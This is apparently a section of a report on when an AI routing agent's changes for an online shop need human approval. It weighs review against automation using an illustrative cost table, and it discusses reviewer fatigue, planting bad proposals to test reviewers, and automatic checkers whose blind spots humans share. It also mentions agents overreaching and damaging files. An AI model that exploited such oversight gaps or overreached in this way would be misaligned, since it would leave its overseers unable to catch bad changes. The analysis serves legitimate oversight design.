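### Approve everything, automate within limits, or automate fully?

The case for having people approve every change rests mostly on what a company can't measure. Nobody knows in advance which small edit will cause a large loss, and a person may know about a courier strike that the agent has no record of. The vLLM project comes fairly close to this position. It would require a separate, explicit review for any automatic operation of its loop, except online learning among approved models. But the coding studies suggest that reviewers who see every change may stop reading them.

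Thoughtworks argues that a company should set limits for each workload on how much quality, cost and delay may vary, and let software move work between models within those limits. The software would test each move on copied traffic and be able to reverse it. Thoughtworks' main argument is that review boards designed for choosing databases can take months, by which time prices have changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a similar view from Microsoft, which told a consultation by the American standards agency NIST that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers.

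Limits help only if someone commits to them. Yan also tested standing rules, which let people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each type of action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed every action from the start. A company that marks every routing field as "ask a person" still requires approval for everything.

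Full automation is faster than human approval, and the low rate at which people catch problems strengthens the case for it. ParetoBandit showed in simulation that a router can respond to a price change without human approval. Anthropic's figures favour an automatic check over tired people by a wide margin, but they concern dangerous commands, which software can recognise from the text and its context. A routing change that slightly lowers accuracy on missing parcels looks harmless in the file. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

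Automation within limits seems the best default for routing. Most changes are small and reversible, so they don't justify a review, but a few could do harm that accuracy monitoring would never detect. The hard part is deciding which changes need review.

### Sorting changes by who should approve them

The figures below are assumptions for the shop. The loss column gives the harm a bad change does before someone stops it (*L* × *T*), and the delay column gives the gain lost while a good change waits for approval (*G* × *d*).

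| Change | Chance it is bad | Catch rate | Loss | Delay | Cost of review | Review is worth | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback in an outage | 5% | 50% | $1,000 | $740 | $100 | $25 | $803 |
| Small threshold shift | 10% | 30% | $700 | $20 | $50 | $21 | $68 |
| New model, same provider | 10% | 50% | $4,760 | $120 | $100 | $238 | $208 |
| New provider | 20% | 70% | $60,000 | $1,200 | $2,000 | $8,400 | $2,960 |
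| Safety-related class | 5% | 50% | $200,000 | $25 | $500 | $5,000 | $524 |

If model A goes down, about 830 order-status questions an hour go unanswered. At $1 per unanswered question, waiting an hour for approval costs about $740 more than sending the questions to model C. The router should switch to a fallback model at once, without waiting for approval. A person should approve the list of fallback models beforehand, when there is time to check that each is allowed to handle customers' data.

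A reviewer can approve a range of threshold values once and let the agent move the threshold within it, as long as the automatic accuracy test still runs on each complete new file.

When an agent proposes a new model for a large class of requests, such as order status, one reviewer should decide within a day. For small classes, a canary release and an automatic stopping rule are usually enough if the provider and its data terms stay the same.

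Human approval is worth the delay when the change adds a new provider. Accuracy monitoring won't detect that a provider stores conversations in the wrong country, so the fault may last a long time. A lawyer who reads the contract has a good chance of finding it. New providers are also rarely added, so a ten-day delay is acceptable.

**Safety-related class.** Suppose the shop sells batteries and some customers ask what to do when one overheats. The $200,000 in the table could represent a 2% chance of a $10 million claim. That estimate is little better than a guess, but even if only one proposal in a hundred were bad, review would be worth $1,000, about twice what it costs. A named person who knows the products should approve every change to this class, including changes to its thresholds and fallbacks.

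### Making review informative

A shop that reviews fewer changes can spend more time on each. Grouping minor edits also gives the reviewer one substantial decision instead of twenty trivial ones, and the shop can still release the edits one at a time to see which of them causes any drop in accuracy. But a change held for a monthly meeting waits 15 days on average. That delay would cost $1,800 for a good order-status switch, so changes with large expected gains should go to a reviewer at once.

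The proposal should show the effects of its edits as well as the edits themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, 31 of which involved approval prompts that showed a command without making its effect clear. A reviewer of the order-status proposal could look at twenty questions that model A answered correctly and model B didn't, with the courier's record beside each. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps, so the reviewer could read the evidence and estimate the loss of accuracy before the screen shows the agent's advice.

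The design of the approval form can influence the decision. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer AI suggestions when they had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected. Asking for written reasons only for refusals makes approval the easier choice, so the shop should ask for a sentence of explanation with approvals too.

The shop can learn the catch rate by planting bad proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls this habituation testing. Reviewers receive materially wrong proposals, which the system blocks from taking effect even if a reviewer approves them. The paper also recommends tracking how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. The planted errors should resemble the ones that automatic checks miss. For example, one proposal might test model B on a week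 with hardly any missing parcels, and another might report the score used to select a model as if it came from a fresh test.

The estimate will be rough. If a reviewer catches six of ten planted proposals, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. At 20 real proposals a year, ten planted ones would make up a third of what the reviewer sees and cost another $1,000 in review time. The test could still reveal a reviewer who catches almost nothing.

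A second model can also read each proposal before a person does. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes planted in scientific papers. People confirmed 83% of the possible mistakes it flagged in unaltered papers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, while all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A routing proposal that leaves missing parcels out of its test has the same kind of gap, so the shop should give the reviewing model a list of what every proposal must contain.

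Models also share some blind spots with each other and with people. If one model drafts the proposal, grades the answers and reviews the result, it may make the same mistake three times, so the reviewing model should at least come from a different developer. In Anthropic's test, people were less likely to stop the dangerous commands that the automatic check had missed. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands.

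Suppose a model catches 60% of bad routing proposals and a person catches 50%. If their mistakes were independent, the two together would catch 80%. If the person did proportionally as badly on the model's misses as Anthropic's testers did, the two would catch about 68%. In the order-status example, adding the person's review after the model's would then be worth about $36, or $95 if the mistakes were independent. Both figures are below the review's $100 cost, so using a model this good as the first reviewer would remove the financial case for having a person approve that change.
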